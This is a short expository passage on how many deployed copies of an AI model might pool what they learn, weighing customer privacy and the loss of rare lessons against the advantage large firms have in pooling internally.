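A developer could try to protect customers by keeping only lessons that many copies had learned separately. This filter would remove most secrets, because few customers share the same one. It would also remove lessons from rare cases that only one copy had encountered, such as an unusual reaction to a drug, which are the cases where having a million copies would help most. People could review rare lessons and strip out the names, but a lesson stored as a change to millions of weights is much harder to review than a written note.

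Large companies could avoid some of this by pooling lessons internally. A bank with 5,000 copies of a model would have plenty of experience to pool without showing any of it to a competitor. A firm with three copies would have little experience to pool, so it would have to share with outsiders or accept a model that learned more slowly.
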